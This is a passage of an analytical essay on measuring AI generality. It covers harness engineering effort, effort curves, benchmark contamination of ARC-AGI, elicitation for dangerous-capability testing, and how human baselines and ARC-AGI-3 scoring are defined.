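Their stand-in for generalization difficulty is the exponential of ten times the distance between a new task's solution and the nearest solution in the training set. The tasks in their experiments were on average 0.09 from the training set, which gives a weight of about 2.5. A task at 0.85, roughly where their top level of generalization begins, would get a weight of about 4,900. They chose the constants from trends in their own experiments, and other constants could have ranked systems differently.

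They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, on 16 kinds of task. The smallest GPT-2 got the best score, 7,903. A version more than four times as large wrote slightly better programs, with an average quality of 0.708 against 0.697, but it scored only 6,390 because it had used twice as many examples and about 46 times as much computation. The index therefore rewards efficient learning, at least in terms of the resources it counts.

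The calculation barely accounts for priors. All four models had already trained on large amounts of web text, but Venkatasubramanian and colleagues represented this training with the same small constant for every model. The distance measure also leaves it out. It compares a new task only with the fine-tuning examples, so it would not change if the web text had contained the answer.

They acknowledge that priors are difficult to quantify and suggest scoring a system with and without a given prior. This could work for a hand-written rule, which an engineer can delete. For a language model, it would mean comparing the model with an untrained copy of itself. They also wonder whether people should receive an infinite penalty for their priors, which they have had thousands of years to build up.

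### Work hidden in training

Much of the work on language models now goes into training. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter in the newsletter The Batch (2025), the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes how a leading laboratory gets a model to do well in a niche of finance or healthcare, or in one programming language. Researchers find or generate a lot of data for that domain, then clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it.

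To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may do the even more laborious work of building many "RL gyms". These are simulated environments where a model practises a narrow set of tasks and reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds. Ng thinks current models are much more general than earlier AI but far less general than people, who adapt to more tasks after reading vastly less text.

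In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge describes some of these environments as pixel-perfect copies of particular websites, such as Airbnb or Amazon. Laboratories combine them with many recordings of people doing the most common tasks. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when specialists helped programmers write their knowledge out as rules. Now specialists supply worked examples, and laboratories train models on them.

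*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that high-quality human data is the main marginal cost of training a leading model. The comparison covers final training runs and excludes the capital cost of computers, so it doesn't show that laboratories spend more on data than on hardware overall.

A count of custom engineering that starts at a model's release omits the earlier work of building in knowledge and training the model. If a laboratory has built copies of two hundred accounting packages for training and paid bookkeepers to record their work in them, a firm may need only five minutes to set up the released model for its invoices.

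Benchmarks make this worse, because laboratories can see from them which skills will get attention. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that he lost trust in benchmarks during 2025. Benchmarks almost by construction have answers that a computer can check, so laboratories can turn them into training material. Karpathy says that teams inevitably build training environments close to the benchmarks, which raises scores without anyone training on the test questions.

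### How ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were absorbed

Chollet had seen this danger in 2019. He wanted a test nobody could practise for, so he chose puzzles that seemed hard to generate in large numbers. They remained hard to generate for several years, until language models became good enough to write them.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do it. A developer asks a model to generate more puzzles of the same kind and solve them, checks the answers with a program, trains the model on the successful reasoning, and repeats. This can scale to millions of puzzles. The private test puzzles are still new to the model, but it has trained on so many similar ones that it needs to adapt very little. The result resembles Chollet's lookup table, except that it stores ways of reasoning as well as answers.

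Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, say that this kind of overfitting is now happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Their evidence comes from tests of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles were given as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Yet in its reasoning the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

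This is good evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, but much weaker evidence of how that material got there or how much it helped. The puzzles and their colour code have been public since 2019, and competitors have published programs for solving them, so a model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages without any laboratory generating similar puzzles. Learning that 3 means green also doesn't give a model the rule of a new puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, and can't measure the size of its effect.

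The public competition provides more direct evidence that artificial puzzles help, because the entrants disclosed their methods. NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won in 2025 with 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, relied heavily on artificial puzzles. It also trained its model further on each puzzle's examples during the test, so the 24% reflects more than the artificial data.

Chollet and colleagues also accept that reasoning models have made real progress and can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from their training. Real adaptation and dense practice probably both raised the scores, but nobody outside the laboratories can work out how much each contributed. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues more harshly that modern AI research can reach almost any abstract target by combining computing power, artificial data and search. That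 may be true for known targets, but developer-aware generalization concerns targets that researchers don't know.

ARC Prize responded in ARC-AGI-3 by deliberately making the private games unlike the public ones, and by trying to discount systems that trained on look-alike games or used custom harnesses. Training on look-alikes is much harder to police, because testers can refuse to run a harness but can't inspect the training data of a model offered only through an online interface.

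### Total effort and remaining effort

A firm that wants a model to enter invoices could reasonably reply that it doesn't care how much built-in knowledge and training the model has, because the laboratory has already done that work and paid for it. If the model needs five minutes of set-up, the firm needs to know that figure, and a measure that penalised the model for its knowledge and training would mislead a buyer.

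The reply also includes an economic argument. If the laboratory's accounting project took twenty engineer-years, or about 34,000 hours, and 50,000 firms use the result, that is roughly 40 minutes per firm. If each firm instead spent a month customising a model itself for the same work, that would be about 150 hours per firm. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discusses this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) and partly accepts it, agreeing that it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools, such as browsers and terminals, once for everybody.

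Patel objects that a lot of work isn't common. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her job had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and a training pipeline would not be worth building for that one judgement, then another for the next small task. People are valuable because an employer doesn't have to build a pipeline for each task they do.

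In terms of the arithmetic above, the number of users has dropped from 50,000 to one. Training can hide effort only when someone expects enough demand to justify doing the work in advance.

The argument between the firm and Patel is easier to follow once two quantities are separate:

- **Remaining effort** is the custom engineering that people still have to add to a released model before it reaches the human baseline on a task.
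- **Total effort** also includes the work that the model's makers put into that task, or into close relatives of it, before release.

Neither remaining effort nor total effort is the "true" measure of generality. A buyer can use remaining effort to estimate what a job will cost. Total effort is relevant to how well the system would cope with a job nobody has prepared it for.

Two models can need the same remaining effort on a task even though their makers put very different amounts of work into it beforehand. Suppose that models X and Y each need five minutes of set-up to enter invoices, but X's makers spent a year on accounting and Y's makers never considered it. A count of remaining effort ranks them equal. If both are then used to value antique jewellery, which neither model's makers considered, Y may well need another five minutes, while X may need four months. The invoice result is accurate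 for invoices but doesn't help a buyer predict the set-up needed for jewellery.

If a system's makers did nothing to prepare it for a task, the effort still needed to reach human performance equals the total effort, so testers can measure the system's generality without knowing its history. Keeping test questions private doesn't guarantee this, as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 showed, because makers can prepare for a type of task without seeing the particular questions. The whole type has to be unfamiliar to the system, and testers often have to guess whether it is, because laboratories say little about their training data.

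Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, building in individual skills is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not imminent. Laboratories are spending heavily on building in skills, which suggests to him that they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. Millidge also became slightly more inclined to expect a long wait, because the need for such carefully made data implies that the models lack some core ability to learn.

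This argument's weak point is that it treats built-in skills and the ability to learn as alternatives, when practice on many varied tasks may itself reduce the work that the next task needs. Cotra's hope that practice on games would transfer to professional work is one such conjecture. If skills do transfer this way, a laboratory that spends heavily on one skill after another also gains generality, and the engineering effort needed should fall even on tasks it never prepared for. Otherwise, effort should fall only on the prepared tasks and stay roughly level on the others. Repeating the same kind of test on unprepared tasks with each new model would help settle this, whereas the amount that laboratories spend is compatible with both views.

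Automated preparation further complicates the idea of total effort. In the loop that produces ARC look-alikes, a model writes and solves the puzzles, and a program checks the answers. A few engineers might set it up in weeks, after which it could produce millions of examples with almost no human labour. Under Chollet's formula, that experience would greatly lower the system's score wherever it taught the system something new. Custom engineering covers only work that people do, so a count of it would come to a few weeks.

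Chollet's formula and the custom-engineering measure disagree about such a training loop. If a laboratory could use it for any job and have a competent model by the next morning, an employer would call the system extremely general, while Chollet would say that it learns inefficiently and relies on a great deal of practice. For now, the loop needs a reliable way to check answers. A program can compare an invoice entry with a correct ledger, but somebody would have to decide what makes a good valuation of antique jewellery and build a checker for it, and that work counts as custom engineering.

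## How the engineering can be counted

Remaining effort can be counted in several ways, including hours worked, lines of prompt written, examples supplied and tests run. Suppose an engineer at the firm with the invoices spends sixteen hours on a 300-line prompt, includes forty sample invoices and tests it sixty times before it matches the median clerk. A rival system might need more hours but fewer examples, so which system looks more general would depend on the unit used.

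### Six units

Each of the six candidates below catches something real, and a developer can shrink each number without making the system any more general.

| Unit | What it catches | How a developer can shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | Every kind of work, including thinking and failed attempts | Leave out the failed attempts, or use someone who has solved the same problem before |
| Money | Hours, plus bought data, contractors and computing | Move the work to cheaper contractors, or use in-house staff and computers without charging for them |
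| Length of the task-specific prompt and code | The finished product, which an outsider can check later | Move instructions into an outside file or library, or fine-tune them into the model |
| Number of task-specific parts, such as tools and checks | How much of the harness exists only for this task | Merge five tools into one |
| Worked examples supplied | Knowledge that the developer hands over as answers | Write the rule behind the examples into the prompt |
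| Test runs used for tuning | How much the developer learned from the test itself | Tune on a private set of nearly identical tasks |

Code length is the easiest measure to check and probably the worst guide to effort. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines and a single tool, yet scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's Codex has over a million lines and scored 69.1%. The two ran on different models, so the scores don't show that less code is better. But much of the extra code in the large agents is for safety, the user interface and error recovery, which the benchmark doesn't score.

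Hardly any of that code is custom engineering, because Codex's programmers wrote it for programming in general. Anyone counting lines first has to sort them by whether the author would have written them without this task in mind. A line describing a supplier's page layout is easy to sort. A rule such as "check every total twice" is harder, because it helps with both invoices and tax returns.

Counting test runs, unlike counting hours, helps show how much of a gain could be luck. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, agents had to pick 10,000 training examples out of 665,000 for a small model that answers questions about images. The score was the trained model's average on eight benchmarks. Ten random selections averaged 31.9 and the best scored 32.5, so a developer with no ideas could gain 0.6 points by trying ten times and keeping the best result. The agents also kept the best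 of their ten tries, so the fair comparison is with the best random selection. Claude Code, the strongest agent, averaged 33.7, which is 1.8 points above the random average but only 1.2 above the best random selection.

Hours are still the best main unit. They come closest to what a firm must spend before it can use a system, and they can measure work on prompts, tools and sets of examples. But they depend heavily on the engineer and the engineer's own tools. Someone who has a coding agent write a 3,000-line harness may finish in ten minutes, and ten minutes is then the right figure because custom engineering is work that people do.

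Testers should record the number of test runs as well as the hours of engineering. Otherwise, a developer with an automatic prompt tuner could fit a prompt to the test in 5,000 runs overnight and report half an hour of work.

### Grading the harness when nobody logged the hours

Nobody can reconstruct the engineering hours behind most published results, but a reader can often see how much of the decision-making is built into the harness rather than left to the system. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* grades this on five levels. All the scores below come from Claude Code with ten tries per session.

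| Rung | What the agent received | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | The task, its limits and the commands | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Data strategies | An optional list of approaches | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Research papers | Optional summaries of published methods | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Self-research | An order to justify each try with an observation and a hypothesis | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Adapt papers | An order to choose a published method for each try and turn it into code | 34.0 | 34.9 |

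Scores don't rise steadily from rung to rung. Agents on the self-research rung gave better reasons for what they tried but got worse results than agents with no help. The top rung produced the best score, but its results ranged from 32.6 to 34.9, a spread much wider than the gap between its average and the open prompt's. The study concludes that a heavier harness is not always better and recommends that evaluators report the strength of the harness along with the score.

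On the top rung, the agent still chooses the method and writes the code. A scripted pipeline, in which the developers fix the order of the steps, would be a higher rung. *It's Not the Size* (2026) includes such a rung in its tests of small models with two or three billion parameters. Its ladder goes from a bare prompt to the same prompt inside simple markers, and then to a fixed sequence of planning, executing, verifying and recovering.

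A ladder of this kind shows how many decisions the developers took away from the system, and readers can apply it to old results. It has two weaknesses as a measure of effort. The distance between rungs is undefined, so we can't tell whether moving up two rungs takes twice as much effort as moving up one. The ranking also depends only on the form of the help, not its content. An optional hint that names the winning method helps more than a strict protocol that doesn't, but it ranks lower.

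Engineering can also take less human labour than it appears to. For the top rung, for example, the researchers had Claude Code compile the method summaries from published papers.

### What a definition has to fix

Barbaste and colleagues argue that defining the smallest sufficient harness requires fixing the tasks, the model, a measure of the harness's complexity and a target success rate. The smallest sufficient harness is then the least complex one that beats the target. They did not measure it for any system, but they guess that success climbs steeply with the first few elements, such as a command line and a way to edit files, and then levels off.

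For the invoice job, the tasks could be next month's invoices, and the model would be one exact version. The measure would use hours instead of complexity, and the median clerk's accuracy instead of the target success rate.

The list needs a fifth item, the budget for running the system, because computing can replace engineering. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes a method in which a model writes 100 solutions to each maths problem and a trained checker picks one. This made each answer about 200 times as expensive. A tester who allows that expense may find that a system needs no task-specific tools, while one who doesn't may spend a week building some.

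### The effort curve

With those choices made, each task has a least sufficient effort, *e*, which is infinite if the system never reaches the human baseline. For an allowance of *b* hours per task, the effort curve is then:

F(b) = number of tasks with e ≤ b ÷ number of tasks

Suppose testers give systems A and B four new jobs and find that they need the following hours of work.

| Task | System A | System B |
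|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 0 | 1 |
| Drafting a tenancy contract | 0 | 1 |
| Planning a hospital rota | 2 | 1 |
| Valuing antique jewellery | Not reached | 1 |

With no set-up, A leads 50% to 0%. With an hour allowed per task, B leads 100% to 50%. A rises to 75% at two hours and stays there however much time is added. The curves cross, so neither system is more general at every budget. A is the better choice for a buyer with no engineers, and B is the better choice for a buyer whose engineer can spend an hour on each task.

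*When Agents Fail* (2026) paired several models with several harnesses, the software built around a model, and found that changing the harness can reverse the models' ranking on the same benchmark. Its harnesses aren't ordered by engineering effort, so the results don't show how each model's performance changes with effort.

An average of the hours would hide the crossing, and A has no finite average because one of its entries is infinite. If the testers drop the jewellery task, A averages 40 minutes and looks better than B because its failure isn't counted. If they enter 100 hours for the failure, A averages 25.5 hours, almost all of it from a number they made up. The median is one hour for both systems, so it doesn't distinguish them.

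The curve also depends on whether the jobs share any engineering work. B's four hours might go into four separate harnesses or into one that serves all four jobs. This matters when the buyer has a fixed number of hours for all the jobs together. The table gives the number of jobs each system can do within that total.

| Total hours available | System A | System B, separate harnesses | System B, one shared harness |
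|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

B overtakes A at the fourth hour with separate harnesses, but within the first hour with a shared one. The shared harness may not count as custom engineering. If its author had none of the four jobs in mind, it is a general-purpose harness, and B's custom engineering is zero throughout. Testers could check this by trying the harness on a fifth job that its author had never heard of.

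### The least effort is only an upper limit

The zeros in these tables are exact, but the other hours are upper limits because a better engineer might need less time. The measured effort curve therefore lies on or below the true one.

This weakens comparisons between systems. A needed two hours for the hospital rota and B needed one, but a more thorough search might cut A's figure to half an hour. The comparison is fair only if the search was equally thorough for both systems, and often it isn't. Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that the evaluation group METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it evaluated and did lighter work on the rest.

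More work on a harness can also make the system worse, so a tester can overshoot the right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, model a harness as a number of scripted stages, after which the agent finishes the task alone. Each scripted stage shortens what the agent has to manage by itself, but it is also one more step that can fail. In their simplest case:

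chance of success = (reliability of one scripted stage)^m × chance of finishing the rest alone

Let *m* be the number of scripted stages. Suppose a job has four stages and a scripted stage works 90% of the time. With no scripted stages, the agent finishes the whole job 55% of the time. Its chance of finishing the stages left to it rises to 75% if there are three, 90% if there are two and 97% if there is one.

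| Stages scripted | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 66% |

If the human baseline is 70% and an agent reaches it with half of a script but not with all or none of it, a tester who tries only the bare agent and the full script will record "not reached". These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues also found that partial harnesses could beat complete ones on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The effort curve still never falls, because an engineer with four hours can stop after two.

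For the same reason, the work that went into a harness is weak evidence of the work a task needs. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two heavily developed coding products with METR's simpler harnesses. The comparison used METR's time horizon, which is roughly the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code beat a very simple loop in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5%. The products may have been at a disadvantage, since their makers designed them for a user who checks in and METR's tasks run unattended.

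Testers could avoid the problem by measuring how long a typical engineer takes, instead of the least time anybody could take. Ten engineers of similar experience would get the same briefing and up to eight hours, and the testers would report the median. If somebody later found a much faster solution, that figure would still stand. But testing two systems on four tasks, with a new engineer for each attempt, could take 640 hours of engineers' time. Barbaste and colleagues thought just running their eleven agents on a shared set of tasks would take ten times the effort of their whole study, and they didn't attempt it.

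### Elicitation looks at the other end of the curve

People who test models for dangerous abilities also search for better prompts and tools, but they want to know the most a model can do with a lot of effort, while generality is about how much it can do with little. A model that helps with a cyberattack only after a month of engineering isn't very general at cyberattacks, but it is still dangerous if somebody is willing to do that work.

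Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how much such effort improves performance. They reviewed improvements made after a model's main training and estimated how many times more computing power that training would have needed to raise the score by the same amount. If a model trained with computing power C and then improved does as well as an unimproved model trained with C′, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

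Most of the improvements studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in computing power, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt was worth an increase of over 26 times on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, and asking the model to think step by step was worth over nine times on many benchmarks. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures were rough, often lower limits, and came from other researchers' results.

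The estimates leave out human labour. They put the one-time cost of the solved examples at zero, though somebody had to write them. The models are also old. Developers now train models to reason step by step before release, so users no longer have to ask for it, and that work no longer counts as remaining effort.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI requires the companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they test a model. The methods must also match what likely misusers could do and how people will ordinarily use the model. On the effort curve, this means measuring performance at both the level of effort a plausible criminal could make and the level an ordinary customer would make.

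*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public testing bodies, warns that testers can miss abilities a model doesn't show under default settings, or overstate its abilities by tuning too closely to the test. It recommends that testers who tune in repeated steps record each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the result. If they also recorded the hours spent, the log would supply the data for an effort curve, because a tester who starts from nothing and works towards maximum performance often passes the human baseline on the way.

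It is unsettled whether better models need less of this help. Starace ran five models with three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of research and office-style tasks, and predicted that the stronger models would depend less on the harness, but this prediction failed. The score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, varied by 28 percentage points between harnesses on the harder tasks. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap in either case.

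By contrast, *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that models with higher average scores varied less across its seven harnesses (a correlation of −0.76). But the model with the best average, whose average score varied very little between harnesses, still differed by about nine percentage points in how often it earned full marks. For a job like invoice entry, where a nearly correct payment is still wrong, full marks are probably closer to the human baseline.

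The three harnesses used on GAIA were all general-purpose, so none of the variation Starace reported came from custom engineering. The zero point of an effort curve, where no custom engineering has been done, therefore depends on which general harness the testers start from, and they have to name it.

### The operating system from one prompt

For $916.92, Google's agents built a basic operating system that could run the game Doom. Google (2026) reports 93 subagents, 15,314 model calls and more than 2.6 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), but no engineers' hours, so the human effort is hard to work out afterwards.

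In *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues call the "single prompt" claim misleading. They ask how specific the thousands of lines of instructions were, which also affects how to count them.

Google mentions the thousands of lines when describing how it organised the agents. They are therefore probably standing instructions for the seven kinds of agent on the team, and the request for an operating system may have been quite short. The lines still took work to write, but their purpose affects how to count that work. Google says the agents also reproduced a small version of AlphaZero and built a photo editor, a messaging app and a collaboration platform.

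Suppose the team's instructions took 400 hours to write. If they serve only the operating system, its custom engineering is 400 hours. If Google wrote them for all five projects, each project's share is 80 hours. If they are a general-purpose harness, the custom engineering is only the time spent on the short request, perhaps an hour.

Some evidence supports each reading. Google used features available to all customers of its agent software, which suggests a general harness. But it added its anti-cheating measures after a run on the operating system finished suspiciously fast, because the agents had read records of past runs that the team had forgotten to clear. What the engineers learned from earlier runs therefore shaped the final set-up. A count of test runs would include every run, while the price of $916.92 covers only the last.

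Rabanser and colleagues worry that Google fitted the harness to this one project. Outsiders can now partly check this, because Google offers the same agent team to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. A subscriber can give the team a project that Google never tried, such as a payroll program, and compare the result with a single agent's. A good result would suggest that the harness's thousands of lines are general, but it wouldn't show how long they took to write.

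## What counts as human performance

A lower human baseline makes a system look more general because the system needs less engineering to reach it. Suppose the invoice system enters 92% of invoices correctly as delivered, reaches 96% after sixteen hours of work by the engineer, and then stops improving. The firm could compare the system with any of three people.

| Baseline | Invoices entered correctly | Engineering the system needs |
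|---|---|---|
| A clerk in the first week | 90% | None |
| The median clerk | 96% | 16 hours |
| The best clerk | 99.5% | Not reached |

The clerks' results also depend on the conditions. They will do better with a calculator, more time per invoice, or a bonus for accuracy. If a trainee gives up halfway through the pile, the firm has to decide whether to count that attempt as a failure or leave it out.

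### Choosing the people and the conditions

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, counted 146 papers that gave one and 305 that did not. When there is a baseline, readers need to know how the testers got it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how uncertain the human result is, and any important differences between the human and AI tests.

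*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education, with the same instructions, examples and tools as the AI. Testers would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, instead of comparing it with one "human" figure. This shows the whole range of human performance, but an effort curve still needs a cut-off, because a system might need no engineering to reach the 50th percentile and a month of it to reach the 90th.

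It is hard to give people the same tools as the AI without changing what a test measures. If a harness includes a search engine, a test of historical knowledge instead tests how well people and the AI search. The framework also comes with the caveat that crediting a model with what its harness adds is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

Most human samples are simply people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and online workers, as Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out. They want to use the world population as the reference. On their scale, the difficulty of a question is:

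level = −log_B (share of the world's people who would answer it correctly)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues start from existing results, including international school tests, and ask a language model to adjust them for age, access to education and how much people forget after leaving school. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of its subgroups, and the best version made small errors. That is encouraging, but it doesn't test the much larger extrapolation from people who have taken such tests to everybody else.

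### ARC-AGI-3's baseline

ARC Prize has tested people more thoroughly than most benchmark makers and has published enough detail for outsiders to see what its baseline means. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, who tried 414 candidate games.

About ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt. They received no instructions on how to play and did not know that the test had anything to do with AI. Players earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game solved. Staff asked players to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

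ARC Prize says that people and models had identical information, but the conditions still differed. The models read each frame as text and could keep notes, while people saw a coloured picture and had no scratch pad. People also earned nothing extra for finishing a game in fewer moves, so they had little reason to keep their move counts low.

For each level of a game, ARC Prize counts the actions taken by each person who completed it and uses the "upper median" of only those counts as the baseline. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-lowest count.

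Leaving out players who did not finish a level matters most on the last, hardest levels. Eleven people tried the public game dc22 and four finished it, so the baseline for its final level comes from the player who ranked third out of eleven. Fourteen tried bp35 and two finished, so the baseline comes from the slower of the two, who ranked second out of fourteen. Nearly everybody completes the early levels of most games, so the baseline there is close to a typical player's performance.

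ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels. The same report defines the baseline more accurately as the median among players who completed the level. On a hard level, the two medians differ considerably because the second excludes everyone who failed.

### The scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 turns action counts into a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level that the AI completes:

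level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with weights of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. In a five-level game the weights add up to 15, so the first level counts for a fifteenth of the score and the last for a third. The public games have between six and ten levels, weighted the same way.

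A game's score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final result is the average score over all games.

| What the AI does in a five-level game | Calculation | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the human baseline on every level | 15 ÷ 15 | 100% |
| Takes twice the human actions on every level | (1 ÷ 2)² | 25% |
| Matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3, then gets stuck | (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 | 40% |
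| Uses 10% fewer actions than the baseline on levels 1 to 3, then gets stuck | 6 × 1.15 ÷ 15 = 46%, above the game limit | 40% |
| Uses 10% fewer actions on levels 1 to 4, but 19% more on level 5 | (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.71) ÷ 15, just above 100% | 100% |

*ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions so that a wasteful solution earns little credit. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, rather than the 50% it would score without the square.

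The paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, confirms the 115% maximum. *Schema* (2026), a study of an agent that plays the games by writing programs to model them, also applies the cap after squaring.

Whether the cap is applied before or after squaring can change a score noticeably. Suppose an AI uses 20% fewer actions than the baseline on the first four levels and twice as many on the fifth. It scores 85% if the cap comes after squaring and 96.5% if it comes before.

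At the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best player on each level, and no level could score more than 100%. The *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that ARC Prize switched to the median player and the 115% cap on 14 April, and it lists no later change to the scoring. ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. First, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route, so a strict baseline partly measured luck. Second, under the old cap, a player who comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. The AI in the last row of the table would have scored 90%.

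Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. The increase was small partly because most AI scores were very low at the time, and partly because the new baseline is sometimes the same as the old one. When only two or three people complete a level, the upper median is still the second-best player. In five of the 25 public games, no more than three people finished the last level.

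With the higher cap, an AI also no longer has to match the baseline on every level to score 100%, as the last row of the table shows. ARC Prize still describes a score of 100% as matching the baseline on every level.

To save money, *ARC-AGI-3* also stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect negligible because finishing the level at that point would earn only 4%. But levels come in sequence, so a model stopped on level 2 can't try levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the weight. The cutoff can therefore lower the score of a model that learns slowly at first and then plays well.

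### How "100% solvable" fits with an average of 48%

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Both figures can be right, because the first is the share of games that people can solve and the second is the average tester's score.

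| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | The share of games that at least two people finished |
| 42% | The share of attempts at the public games in which the player finished every level |
| 48% | The average tester's estimated RHAE score on the public games |

The 42% comes from adding up ARC Prize's published table, which lists 145 complete solutions in 342 plays. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of twelve finished sp80. OpenAI's estimate is consistent with these counts. Players who got stuck still earned credit for the levels they had completed, while many who finished lost some for taking more actions than the baseline. A player who finishes with uneven efficiency also scores below 100%. For example, someone who needs two-thirds of the baseline actions on half the levels, by weight, and one and a half times the baseline on the rest averages about 80%, because the cap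 limits how much the faster levels can make up for the slower ones, whose losses are increased by squaring.

The public games are also easier for people than the private games used for the official scores, so the average tester would probably score less than 48% on the private ones.

The 100% figure is true by design. ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people finished, and kept 135. That bar is fairly low, since a game that only one person in ten could finish would still have about a 26% chance of passing with ten players. *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that ARC-AGI-2 has the same problem. The leaderboard listed human performance as 100% because at least two people had solved each puzzle, but the average participant solved at most about 53% of the puzzles used for official scores.

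Neither average shows the most that people could do. The LessWrong post notes that paying $5 per solution in a fixed-length session rewards people for abandoning hard puzzles and looking for easier ones. ARC-AGI-3 kept this pay scheme, and ARC Prize excluded the sessions of participants who rushed through the games. The median failed attempt in the remaining sessions lasted 5.9 of the 20 minutes allowed. Some of those players might have finished for a larger reward.

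The choice between these figures affects how much set-up a system seems to need. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the simpler harness, above the average tester's 48%, so by that standard the other harness was unnecessary. It came close to 100% only with the other harness.

### Is schooling a kind of engineering?

When the firm compares its invoice system with the median clerk, it counts sixteen hours of engineering for the system and nothing for the clerk. But the clerk has had perhaps 12,000 hours of school lessons, a bookkeeping course and months of correction from colleagues. One objection is that a comparison that counts engineers' work against the machine should also count the work of teachers and managers against the clerk.

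Schooling usually doesn't count as custom engineering because it is general. A clerk who processes invoices didn't learn to read for that purpose, and the same lessons prepared classmates for hundreds of other jobs. A model's training on general text doesn't count either, for the same reason. *ARC-AGI-3* relies on this distinction when it compares a model with a person "walking into our testing center for the first time", who has had years of education but none about the test's games.

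This reply works for reading and arithmetic, but not for the bookkeeping course or the months of correction, which prepare the clerk for a kind of task just as the engineer's prompt prepares the system. A consistent comparison counts both. If colleagues spend 60 hours training a new clerk to the median standard, the system's 16 hours look good, whereas they looked like a defect when the clerk was assumed to need none. The firm also has to train the next clerk, but it can copy the system.

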